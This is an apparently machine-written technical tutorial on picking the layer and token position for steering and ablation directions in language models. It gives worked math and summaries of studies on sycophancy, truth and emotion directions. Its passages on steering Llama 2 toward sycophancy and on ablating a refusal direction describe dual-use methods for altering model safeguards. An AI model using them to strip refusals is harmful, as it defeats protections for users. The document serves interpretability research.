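# Choosing the layer and token position for a steering or ablation direction in a language model

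## What is being chosen, and why it matters

A steering direction is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state, or remove from it, to change how the model behaves. Researchers usually find one by running the model on texts that show a behaviour and texts that don't, then subtracting the average internal state for the second group from the average for the first. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) did this for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Given a prompt that proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 called this a great idea when they added the sycophancy direction, but when they subtracted it, the model declined to recommend the diet and mentioned the sugar and fat.

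A language model has an internal state at every layer and every word of the text, so the subtraction in this recipe gives a different direction for each combination of layer and word. A bad choice can make steering useless. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) steered a Llama model with 8 billion parameters towards conscientiousness and found that steering at some layers changed almost nothing, while at others it did worse than no steering.

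### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Chat models work the same way, and Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat template is the format that turns a conversation into a sequence of tokens. The template puts special control tokens around each message to mark who is speaking, and often adds a few at the end to mark the start of the assistant's reply. Without those last few, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Formats vary, even between two chat models built on the same Mistral base model, but a given model's template tokens are identical in every prompt, whatever the user wrote. This makes them useful for finding a direction, because they provide fixed positions at which to compare prompts.

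Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on. In slightly simplified notation from Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, one layer does this to the vector xᵢ at position i:

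x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next) = x̃ᵢ + FeedForward(x̃ᵢ)

After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it. Three of the four common chat models studied in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) have 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. The fourth, Qwen2.5 7B, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token.

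Layer and token position both limit what a vector can contain. At an early layer, the model may not yet have computed anything as abstract as "this answer flatters the user". An early position may come before the relevant words, and a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. As *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, only the last position has access to the entire input.

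### One candidate for every layer and position

Call the set of texts that show the behaviour P and the set that do not N. Together they are the contrastive sets. Write x(l, i, t) for the residual stream at layer l and position i when the model runs on text t. The difference-of-means direction is

r(l, i) = (1/|P|) Σ x(l, i, t) over t in P − (1/|N|) Σ x(l, i, t) over t in N

*Selective Steering* (2026) calls this difference of averages the most established way of constructing a steering vector. Some researchers pair the texts, such as the same question with a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic answer, and average the differences within pairs. This gives the same vector, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

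Suppose a toy model has a residual stream of two numbers. Two sycophantic texts give (4, 6) and (6, 4), with mean (5, 5), and two non-sycophantic texts give (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1). The difference between the means is r = (5, 5) − (2, 1) = (3, 4).

This vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing it by that length gives its direction, r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) treats length and direction as separate information. The direction is the line along which the two averages differ, and the length is the distance between them.

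Differences in vector length make layers hard to compare. Raj notes that the raw vectors vary in length across layers and behaviours, and that the typical size of the residual stream varies with depth and between models. Adding the raw vector once can therefore be a small change at one layer and a large one at another, and a layer can look effective simply because the change there was larger. To account for this, Raj reports the size of each change as a fraction of the typical size of the residual stream at that layer. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, a study of where sycophancy comes from in training, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) instead discard the vector's length and scale the unit vector by the spread of activations along it.

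The number of candidate directions is the number of layers times the number of token positions considered, so a model with 32 layers and 5 positions has 160. Arditi and colleagues, who developed their selection rule for refusal (a chat model declining a request), compute one vector for each layer and each template token after the user's instruction. Other designs leave only the layer to choose. Panickssery and colleagues read only at the letter of a multiple-choice answer, so they have one candidate per layer. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which studies altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, averages over all the tokens of a response. This gives 28 candidates, and the paper uses the one from layer 20.

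The same layer number can refer to different states in different papers. Arditi and colleagues record the residual stream at the start of a layer and count layers from one. Raj records it after a layer and counts from zero, so Raj's layer 0 is the same state as layer 2 in Arditi and colleagues' numbering. In that numbering, layer 1 holds only the token embeddings. Template tokens are identical in both contrastive sets, so unless the model mixes position information into its embeddings, all five candidates at layer 1 are exactly zero, which leaves 155 usable ones.

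*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) divides selection methods into two broad groups. Some researchers intervene with each of the candidate directions and keep the one with the strongest or most interpretable effect. Others rank the candidates by a statistic, such as their similarity to one another.

### Adding a direction and removing one

Activation addition changes the residual stream while the model runs:

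x′ = x + αr

The multiplier α is the steering strength. Suppose a new text has the activation x = (5, 0) in the toy model. The activation's component along r̂, meaning how far it extends in that direction, is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. With α = 1, the activation becomes (5, 0) + (3, 4) = (8, 4) and the component rises to 8. With α = −1, the activation becomes (2, −4) and the component falls to −2.

At α = 1, the addition moves the average non-sycophantic activation, (2, 1), onto the average sycophantic one, (5, 5), and shifts every other point by the same amount. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* that such a uniform shift turns one set of activations into the other with the least total movement if both are Gaussian clouds that differ only in their centres. They doubt that real activations meet this condition. The activations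 they plotted for two chat models form clusters, and a single shift may suit some clusters better than others.

Directional ablation takes the component along r̂ out of the activation altogether:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

The term r̂ᵀx is the component just calculated. It is a single number, and multiplying it by r̂ turns it back into a vector. For x = (5, 0) the component is 3, so ablation subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4). The component of that result along r̂ is 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0, as intended.

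Ablation differs from addition at a negative strength because addition moves every activation by the same amount, while ablation removes each activation's entire component along r. That component is 3 for the activation above and 10 for an activation of (10, 5). Ablation also does not depend on the length of r, so the problem of unequal pushes at different layers does not arise in the same form. Ablation sets the component to zero, which is not necessarily a normal level. In the toy model, the average non-sycophantic text has a component of 2, so ablation takes a sycophantic text below the ordinary non-sycophantic level.

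### Where a direction comes from and where it goes

Steering or ablating with a direction involves three separate choices, though papers often speak of "the layer" as if there were only one. The source layer is where the researcher computes the direction. The source position is the token at which they read the activations. The intervention layer is where they add or remove the direction, and there may be several. A direction from layer 14 can be used at layer 20 without conversion because the residual stream has the same number of dimensions throughout. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) treats a direction found at one layer as a global direction because all layers read from and write to the same stream. That is a reasonable working assumption, but the direction may not have the same effect at layer 5 as at layer 25.

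Steering is usually applied at one layer and ablation at all of them. Arditi and colleagues add a direction only at its source layer, across all token positions. They ablate a single direction at every layer and token position, twice per layer, after attention and after the feed-forward part. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses both conventions unchanged.

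The asymmetry makes sense given how the residual stream works. An added vector stays in the running sum, so later layers receive it too. Adding it at all 32 layers would leave 32 copies in the sum by the end, if nothing deleted them. Ablating at layer 14 removes the component that earlier layers wrote, but layer 15 can write it back, so keeping it out requires ablation at every layer.

When researchers ablate 160 candidates in turn, each at every layer, only the direction changes between trials. In a layer sweep, they add each layer's direction at its own layer, so the direction and the place of intervention change together. A weak result at layer 5 could then mean that layer 5 yields a poor direction or that it is a poor place to add one. Researchers can't tell which from the sweep alone, but adding the layer 5 direction at layer 14 and the layer 14 direction at layer 5 would help.

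*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), a study of emotion directions, departs from the convention by both steering and ablating at one fixed layer. Later layers can rebuild what its ablations remove, so a weak ablation effect in this study is weaker evidence that the direction is unimportant.

Researchers also differ over which tokens to intervene on. Yang and colleagues add their sycophancy direction at every position, whereas Panickssery and colleagues add theirs only after the user's prompt. The choice of tokens can make a large difference. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) ablated a sentiment direction while a model classified passages from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative. The model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy, and ablating at the commas alone caused nearly half of that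 loss. Although commas have no sentiment of their own, the model had stored a summary of the preceding text there.

### Cosine similarity, log-odds and KL divergence

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, regardless of length. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For example, the cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25 = 0.96. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so even a value of 0.3 is very unlikely by chance.

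Yang and colleagues measure steering as the shift in the log-odds of the sycophantic answer over the alternative. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale that gives more weight to changes near 0 or 1. Going from 50% to 60% is a shift of 0.41, while going from 90% to 95% is a shift of 0.75, because the second change halves the chance of the other answer.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a model's next-token probabilities P before an intervention and Q after it, the divergence is Σ P(t) ln(P(t) / Q(t)), summed over all tokens t, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. If a model gave two tokens 50% each and an intervention made them 90% and 10%, the divergence would be 0.51. Researchers compute it on prompts unrelated to the target behaviour to check for side effects, since a direction that removes sycophancy isn't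 useful if it also badly degrades the model's ordinary output.

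## Choosing the text and the token position to read from

A direction can only capture what differs between the two contrastive sets at the token where researchers read the activations. Four choices are common: the answer letter in a multiple-choice pair, the last token of the prompt, another template token after the user's message, and an average over the tokens of a response. In a chat model, the last prompt token is usually a template token too, because the template adds tokens after the user's message.

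### One sycophancy pair at each position

Suppose a user says they love their new poem, which is full of clichés, and asks whether it is good. The prompt offers two answers: (A) it's wonderful, and (B) it needs work. In Panickssery and colleagues' format, the two texts are identical except for the last letter, which is A in one and B in the other.

Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the difference between the two activations is zero at every token before the answer letter. At the letter, the activations differ because the letters differ and because attention can bring in the content of the chosen option. The model has not yet written any flattering sentences, so the direction may reflect picking the flattering option and miss the tone of a flattering reply.

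Reading at the last prompt token requires prompts that differ earlier. The researcher could drop the two options and begin one prompt with an instruction to agree with the user and the other with an instruction to be honest. The last token is the same in both, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels the token's embedding and leaves what the model has brought in from earlier tokens. That includes the instruction and anything the model has already computed about its reply, but no words of the reply. The other template tokens work the same way.

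For a response average, the researcher lets the model answer under each instruction and averages the activations over the tokens of each answer. The difference now includes the praise and its tone, along with anything else that differs between the answers, such as their length or whether they mention the clichés.

Late tokens can summarise earlier text because of how attention works. Leaving out some details, an attention part adds this to the vector at position i:

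Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ) = Σ a(i, j) V xⱼ, summed over j ≤ i

The attention weights a(i, j) are positive and add up to 1, and the matrix V determines what the model copies from each token. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the last prompt token, so training favours gathering the information the reply depends on at that last token. Reading at this token is common. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) does it for every steering method it compares.

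### The answer-letter confound

Panickssery and colleagues found that activations at the answer letter always separate into an A group and a B group, but they separate by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. If the sycophantic answer were always A, the difference of means would mix sycophancy with the letter A, and no analysis of the data could distinguish them.

Balancing the letters solves this. Let b be the part of a pair's difference that comes from the behaviour, and c the part that comes from having A instead of B. When A is the sycophantic answer, the difference is b + c. When B is, it is b − c. If A is sycophantic in a fraction p of the pairs, the mean difference is

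b + (2p − 1)c

which equals b when p is one half. Suppose b = (1, 0) and c = (0, 5). With A sycophantic in 70% of pairs, the mean is (1, 2), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with b. With a 50–50 split it is (1, 0). The cancellation works as long as the letter effect is the same on average in both groups of pairs, which assigning the letters at random should ensure.

The letters cancel only in the mean. The individual differences are still (1, 5) and (1, −5), each with a cosine similarity of about 0.2 to the mean. Pairs can therefore seem to give different directions for a behaviour when they mostly differ in the letter. Balancing also doesn't remove the model's own bias towards particular answers. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that Tan and colleagues (2024) traced part of the unreliability of steering to models favouring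 answers such as A or Yes, even with balanced data.

The same problem arises outside multiple choice. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how Llama 2 models represent true and false statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China." Activations read at the last word sometimes clustered by that word, so statements ending in "China" grouped together whether they were true or false. They read at the full stop instead, which is the same in every statement. They also chose countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones, so that "China" was no more likely to end a true statement than a false one.

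For multiple-choice pairs, the closing bracket after the letter plays a similar role to the full stop. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reads at the bracket because reading at a fixed token number had often picked up the end-of-text token or padding, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long. The bracket's own embedding cancels in each pair, but attention can still carry information about the letter into the bracket's activation.

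Braun compared reading at the answer with reading at the last prompt token on 36 behaviour datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat. Seven prompt formats varied in whether they included the answer, an instruction and five worked examples. The formats gave different directions for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but none clearly steered better. When the answer was left out, directions from small samples were very close to the direction from all the data. This similarity may partly reflect the instructions or examples shared by all the prompts on one side of the contrast, so it isn't good evidence of a better sycophancy direction. Braun measured steering only on multiple-choice questions, where a direction that misses tone scores no worse.

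### Neighbouring template tokens can give very different results

The choice between adjacent template tokens can matter a great deal. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested the four tokens that end every prompt to Llama 3.1 8B: a marker that opens the header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a newline. They steered towards 512 concepts, including fears, moods and "topophiles" (people who love a particular place). For each concept, they used 400 general statements and put a prefix before half of them, such as a request to personify someone afraid of marriage.

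| Token read | Fears | Topophiles | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header opens | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Header closes | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Newline | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

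For fears, reading one token later cut the share of concepts steered successfully from 74.5% to 9.3%, but for moods the later tokens worked better. These figures come from a supervised method for finding directions, and the paper reports a similar trend for the difference of means.

For the last row, Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced the fixed token with whichever of the four tokens attends most to the prefix at each layer. Trying all 4³² combinations of four tokens across 32 layers would be impossible. The attention rule beat the best fixed token by 17 percentage points on average. It also did better than choosing the token where the two sets of activations were furthest apart. They suspect that this distance also reflects irrelevant differences, such as the shift in token positions that a prefix causes. The attention rule only works when the contrast comes from an inserted passage, so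 it would not apply to the multiple-choice poem pair.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that the best token position to read from can also vary between models because their templates differ in length.

### Varying the source while holding the intervention fixed

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of reading positions. It varies the text the model reads and whether the reading is taken from the last token or the mean of all tokens. The text is a prompt asking for the behaviour, that prompt with an answer showing the behaviour, or the answer alone.

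Ye and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on 20 targets in four families. Eleven targets were things to mention, such as coffee or dogs, and seven were styles, such as happy, flattering or heavy on emoji. The other two were declining to answer and talking nonsense. Each direction came from 16 source prompts, and the steered model answered 70 to 100 unrelated questions per target. An answer counted as a success if a judge model rated it as both showing the target and still readable. For every condition, they searched the same grid of source layers, intervention layers and strengths, and kept the best score. They averaged the results over up to five ways of computing a direction, including the difference of means.

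| Text | Reading | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last token | 33.6% | 50.6% | 58.6% | 47.6% |
| Prompt only | Mean | 16.4% | 40.0% | 43.5% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | Last token | 6.0% | 21.0% | 47.3% | 24.8% |
| Prompt and answer | Mean | 23.1% | 52.7% | 52.1% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | Last token | 7.8% | 24.1% | 33.0% | 21.6% |
| Answer only | Mean | 11.9% | 19.3% | 28.1% | 19.8% |

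Directions read from the last prompt token, before the model had produced any of the behaviour, did best on average. Directions read from the answers alone did worst, even though the behaviour was plainly visible there. Ye and colleagues conclude that good steering directions come from the point where the model is about to produce or continue the behaviour, which they call the execution boundary.

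The last prompt token's lead is less certain for the difference of means. On Gemma, that method scored 78.6% with the mean over prompt and answer and 76.7% with the last prompt token. On Qwen, the mean over prompt and answer also scored slightly higher across all methods. The poor result for answers without a prompt is much more consistent.

To test their explanation, Ye and colleagues wrote prompts that stop just before the behaviour. The prompt for dogs contains an instruction to mention them, three sample answers that do so, and a reply that breaks off after "with my". Reading at the last token of these prompts raised success to 38.9% for Llama, 64.0% for Qwen and 62.5% for Gemma.

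They also tried 16 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, that are finished once the answer appears. Directions from just before the answer steered far better than directions from text containing it. However, timing wasn't the only difference, because the texts with answers had no instruction or examples, and the researchers averaged over all the tokens in those texts instead of reading the last one.

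In another test, they started with directions computed from prompt-and-answer means and removed the component along an execution-boundary direction. Success fell from 52.1% to 30.5% for Gemma, from 52.7% to 33.4% for Qwen and from 23.1% to 14.9% for Llama. This fits their account, but any two good directions for the same behaviour would probably overlap, so some drop was likely anyway.

Their most useful result for building contrastive sets is that negative texts work better when they end in the same words as the positive ones. Much of the activation at the end of a prompt reflects the final question and the half-written reply, whatever the target is, so Ye and colleagues subtracted the activation for the same question and half-written reply without the instruction and examples. Compared with subtracting the activation for neutral prompts that ended in different words, this raised success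 for averaged directions from 60.1% to 86.3% for Gemma, 58.4% to 72.5% for Qwen and 34.8% to 54.6% for Llama. For the poem example, this suggests comparing the same question with and without an instruction to flatter.

The ranking of conditions is more reliable than the percentages. When a different judge model rescored the outputs, Llama's success rate for the last prompt token rose from 33.6% to 79.7%, but answer-only means remained the weakest source for all three models. Keeping the best score from a grid of settings also inflates results, so Ye and colleagues chose the settings on some questions and tested them on others. The last prompt token still beat the answer-only mean by 20 to 29 percentage points. This check doesn't establish whether the last prompt token is better than the prompt-and-answer mean, since their scores were much closer.

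### Narrowing the grid with activation patching

Activation patching can show which positions matter before a researcher computes a direction. The researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. For sycophancy, the two prompts could differ in one word, with the user saying they either "love" or "hate" a poem and asking whether it is good. The prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

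1. Run the model on the "love" prompt and save the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Run it on the "hate" prompt, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. Let the later layers continue from there.
3. Record the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", and compare it with the unpatched run.
4. Repeat for every layer and position.

A large change means the activation at that token position and layer carries information that affects the answer. Checking every combination of 20 tokens and 32 layers takes 640 short runs, none of which requires the model to write a full response. If only two positions mattered, at nine layers each, the researcher would have 18 candidates to test instead of 640.

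Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to find where Llama 2 13B represents truth. Their prompt gave two statements labelled true or false, then an unlabelled one, "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They patched in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and measured how far the model's output shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Three groups of activations mattered. The first was at the city name and probably represented the city. The second was at the end of the statement, over its last word and the full stop. The third was at the end of the prompt and already encoded the model's answer, since converting these activations directly into token scores gave words like "true".

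They chose the group at the end of the statement because it comes after the whole claim but before the answer, and they read at the full stop at layer 15. A later test supported the choice. They computed a difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and added it to this group while the model judged false statements about Spanish vocabulary. This moved the model's answers 77% of the way to those it gave for true statements.

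The best position can change with the model and the text. The 7B and 13B models both stored information about the statement at the full stop, while the 70B model did so for cities but not for Spanish vocabulary. Patching also replaces the whole activation, so it can't show that a single direction carries the information. Directions from late layers at the final position need particular care, because they may do little more than make the model say "Yes".

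### Matching the position to the target

For a property of the prompt, such as whether the user has stated an opinion, the natural place to read is just after the relevant words. Punctuation works well there because it is the same in both sets of prompts and comes before the model does most of the computation for its reply. For properties spread across the whole text, averaging over tokens works better. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) got better results from averaging than from the last token when steering the language a model works in. Nearly every word shows the text's language, while the last token may be only a punctuation mark.

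For a property of the coming answer, such as whether the model will agree with the user, Ye and colleagues' results support reading from the end of the prompt. Adjacent template tokens can differ a lot, so each is worth testing. The answer letter is a reasonable alternative when a balanced multiple-choice dataset already exists, because the paired texts differ by only one token. This position is better suited to capturing which of two answers a model chooses than how it words them.

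For the style or persona of the model's responses, averaging activations over the response tokens makes more sense, because the trait persists while the content changes from word to word. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) generates responses to the same user prompt under two opposed system prompts and averages over the response tokens, though it then fits a classifier instead of subtracting means. The two groups of responses also separate at individual tokens, which matters because steering acts on one token at a time. Averaging within each response before averaging across responses keeps long responses from counting more than short ones.

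Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on persona vectors (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) as an example of averaging over text, and say that those researchers reached a different conclusion about source texts on a small set of traits. Ye and colleagues' own results favour including the prompt in the text when averaging. For difference-of-means directions on Gemma's style targets, the mean over prompt and answer succeeded 96.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the answer alone. Because the mean with the higher success rate includes the prompt's tokens, the result is only indirect evidence for averaging over the response tokens alone.

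## Comparing the directions found at different layers

After choosing a source position, a researcher has one candidate direction per layer, and some of these may be nearly identical. Comparing them takes little computation because the mean activations are already available, and it can reduce the number of candidates to test.

### The cosine matrix

The researcher computes the difference-of-means direction at every layer, using the same contrastive sets and source position, and takes the cosine similarity of every pair of directions. The results go into a square table, with the cosine between the directions from layers l and m in row l and column m.

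The matrix is symmetric with 1s on the diagonal, so 32 layers give 496 distinct pairs. A block of high values along the diagonal is a band of layers that share roughly one direction. If the values fall steadily with distance from the diagonal, the direction rotates a little at each layer. A row that is low everywhere except on the diagonal belongs to a layer whose direction is unlike the others. The signs are worth keeping because every direction points from N to P, so a negative cosine means that the differences at two layers partly oppose each other.

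### Why neighbouring layers agree

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have most of their content in common. Write u(l, i, t) for everything that layer l adds at position i on text t, from attention and feed-forward parts together:

x(l+1, i, t) = x(l, i, t) + u(l, i, t)

Averaging this over the texts in P, and subtracting the average over the texts in N, gives

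r(l+1, i) = r(l, i) + Δu(l, i)

where Δu is the mean of u on P minus its mean on N. The next layer's direction is this layer's direction plus the average difference in what the layer writes.

Suppose the direction starts with length 10, and each layer adds an update of length 5 that is perpendicular to the direction so far and to every other update. By Pythagoras, the length after n layers is √(100 + 25n), and the cosine with the starting direction is 10 / √(100 + 25n). This is 0.89 after one layer, 0.71 after four and 0.50 after twelve. The full matrix for some of these layers is:

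| Layers after the start | 0 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 24 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

A layer's update need not be perpendicular to the existing direction. It can strengthen that direction, which leaves the cosine near 1, or partly delete it. But an update of length 5 can't turn a direction of length 10 by more than 30 degrees, whichever way it points, so the cosine between the directions before and after the update is at least about 0.87. If the cosine between two neighbouring layers is 0.5, the update between them must be at least about 87% as long as the existing direction, and the layer that made it is worth examining.

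High agreement between the directions at neighbouring layers is weak evidence that they capture the intended behaviour, because unintended differences between the two groups of texts also carry over from one layer to the next. A confound such as an unbalanced answer letter would produce similar directions across layers, all containing the same mistake. Sampling error also carries over when every layer uses the same texts, so even a random split of unrelated texts would produce directions that agree. Computing the two layers' directions from separate halves of the texts prevents shared sampling error from inflating their agreement.

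### How fast the direction turns in real models

In 2023, Panickssery and colleagues compared the directions found at different layers of the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 for one behaviour, a preference for smaller immediate rewards over larger later ones. Directions from layers farther apart were less similar, but similarity fell more slowly with distance in the second half of the model. They suggested that the representation of an abstract concept converges and changes little once the model has extracted the information needed to describe it.

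The worked example shows the same slowdown without any convergence. The cosine between the directions at the start and end of the first twelve layers is 0.50, but for the next twelve it is 0.76, because updates of the same size turn a longer vector less. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher can plot the length of r(l+1) − r(l) at each layer. If the representation has converged, these lengths should become small. If they stay large while r grows, the model is still adding new differences between the two sets, and the cosine has become less sensitive to them.

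Other studies have found that directions change much faster from layer to layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares directions for risk-taking in four models with 28 to 34 layers. The absolute cosine between a direction and its counterpart two layers away is about 0.5, and at eight layers it is close to what random vectors would give. These figures are consistent, since a cosine that halves every two layers falls to 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, after eight. One direction, which the paper builds from risk-taking personas, is an exception and keeps a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 even at a distance of 14 to 16 layers. How a researcher builds the contrast can therefore affect how stable the direction is across layers, even within one model.

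How fast a direction turns may also depend on whether the concept is still forming. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) measures how well the residual stream separates two contrastive sets at each layer, and defines a concept allocation zone as a stretch of layers over which a concept forms. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) follows the difference-of-means direction through these zones. Before a zone, the direction is mostly noise. Inside it, the two sets separate and the direction turns substantially, then settles by the zone's last layer. The mean cosine between the direction on entering a zone and on leaving it is 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. The settled direction persists through the next layer on average, but the study doesn't follow it further, so this isn't evidence that it stays fixed in later layers.

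These results suggest looking for a source layer after the direction stops changing quickly from layer to layer, if the matrix shows such a point. The number of layers over which a direction is safe to reuse has to come from a matrix for the specific model and behaviour, because these results don't provide it.

Turning also affects how to test whether two behaviours, such as sycophancy and flattery, share a direction. The risk-taking study takes the cosine between the two behaviours' directions at each layer and averages the cosines. It advises against averaging each behaviour's direction over all layers first, because that mixes vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another. The two directions turn together, so the angle between them can stay stable while each of them changes. When models differ in depth, the study compares layers by relative position, since layer 24 is 86% of the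 way through Qwen2.5 7B but 71% of the way through Ministral 3 8B.

### Which cosines are high enough

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) count a cosine as above chance if it exceeds two standard deviations, or 2/√d. At d = 4,096, the threshold is 2/64, or about 0.03.

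Being more similar than random vectors is a very low bar for directions from different layers, because two layers of one model share everything that earlier layers wrote. A cosine of 0.1 between the directions at layers 10 and 20 is far above chance, but the two are still almost perpendicular. With 496 pairs, about 23 would pass the threshold by luck even if every direction were random.

Raw activations often share a large component, which makes the cosines between them misleadingly high. Zeng and colleagues studied models that generate both text and images. In the middle layers of one model, UniAR, the average cosine was 0.75 between randomly chosen text activations and 0.65 between text and image activations. After they rescaled every activation to the same length and centred the activations by subtracting the overall mean, these averages fell to 0.17 and −0.17 respectively.

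Centring removes a component that vectors share. For example, (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine above 0.999, but they point in opposite directions once their mean, (100, 0), is subtracted from each. A difference of means doesn't need centring, because the subtraction already cancels anything that is equal in both sets. The cancellation is incomplete if the common component is larger on average in one set than in the other. Suppose it averages 102 in P and 100 in N at both of two layers, while the behaviour adds 1 to the second coordinate of the difference at the first layer and −1 at the second layer. The two directions are then (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6 even though the parts that reflect the behaviour are exact opposites. Texts that differ in length or format could cause this imbalance, which is another reason to match the two sets closely.

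### A cosine of 0.9 is less useful for ablation than for steering

Suppose two layers have unit directions a and b with cosine c. Adding a to the residual stream raises the component along b by c, so at 0.9 it delivers 90% of the push that b itself would have given. Ablation is much less forgiving. Removing a from b leaves

b − ca

and the length of this vector is √(1 − c²). At a cosine of 0.9, that is √0.19, so 44% of b survives.

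The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96. Ablating the first vector's direction, (0.6, 0.8), from the second means subtracting 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84). This leaves (1.12, −0.84), whose length is 1.4, or 28% of the original 5. The remainder falls below 10% only when the cosine is above 0.995. At a cosine of 0.5, which the risk-taking study found after just two layers, 87% of the length remains.

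The calculation holds upstream computation fixed. For example, it removes the layer 14 direction from the difference that an unmodified model has at layer 20. A real ablation also removes that direction at every earlier layer, so the difference at layer 20 changes too. If layer 17 writes a new component only because it reads the layer 14 direction, ablating that direction removes both. If layers 15 to 20 compute the behaviour from other information, the remaining difference may be larger than the calculation predicts. The surviving 44% also might not matter, since later layers may not use it. The formula shows that two similar directions can have different ablation effects, but a researcher has to run the ablation to find out whether they do.

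### Using the layer 13 direction at other layers

Panickssery and colleagues also tested whether a direction from one layer works at others. They took the vectors from layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, where steering had worked best in their layer sweep, and added them at earlier and later layers. The vectors still changed the model's behaviour, and at some earlier layers their effect was larger than at layer 13. The effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They concluded that the direction is "not layer-specific but rather a general representation of the target behavior."

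The results at earlier layers only weakly support this. Much of a vector added at layer 10 should still be present at layer 13, and the layers in between can also process it. Adding the direction at layer 10 could therefore work well even if only layer 13 and later layers could use it, and the extra processing might explain the larger effects at some earlier layers.

Adding the vector at later layers is a better test because it can't affect layer 13, and the effect disappeared there. Panickssery and colleagues suggested that the model may have already used the relevant information by then, so changing it has less influence. The direction may also have changed between layers, making the layer 13 vector a poor match for the direction that layers 17 and above use. Or the vector may have been too small. They note that the residual stream generally grows exponentially with depth, so a vector of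 fixed length makes a smaller relative change at later layers. This growth should cause a gradual decline, so it probably doesn't explain a steep drop on its own.

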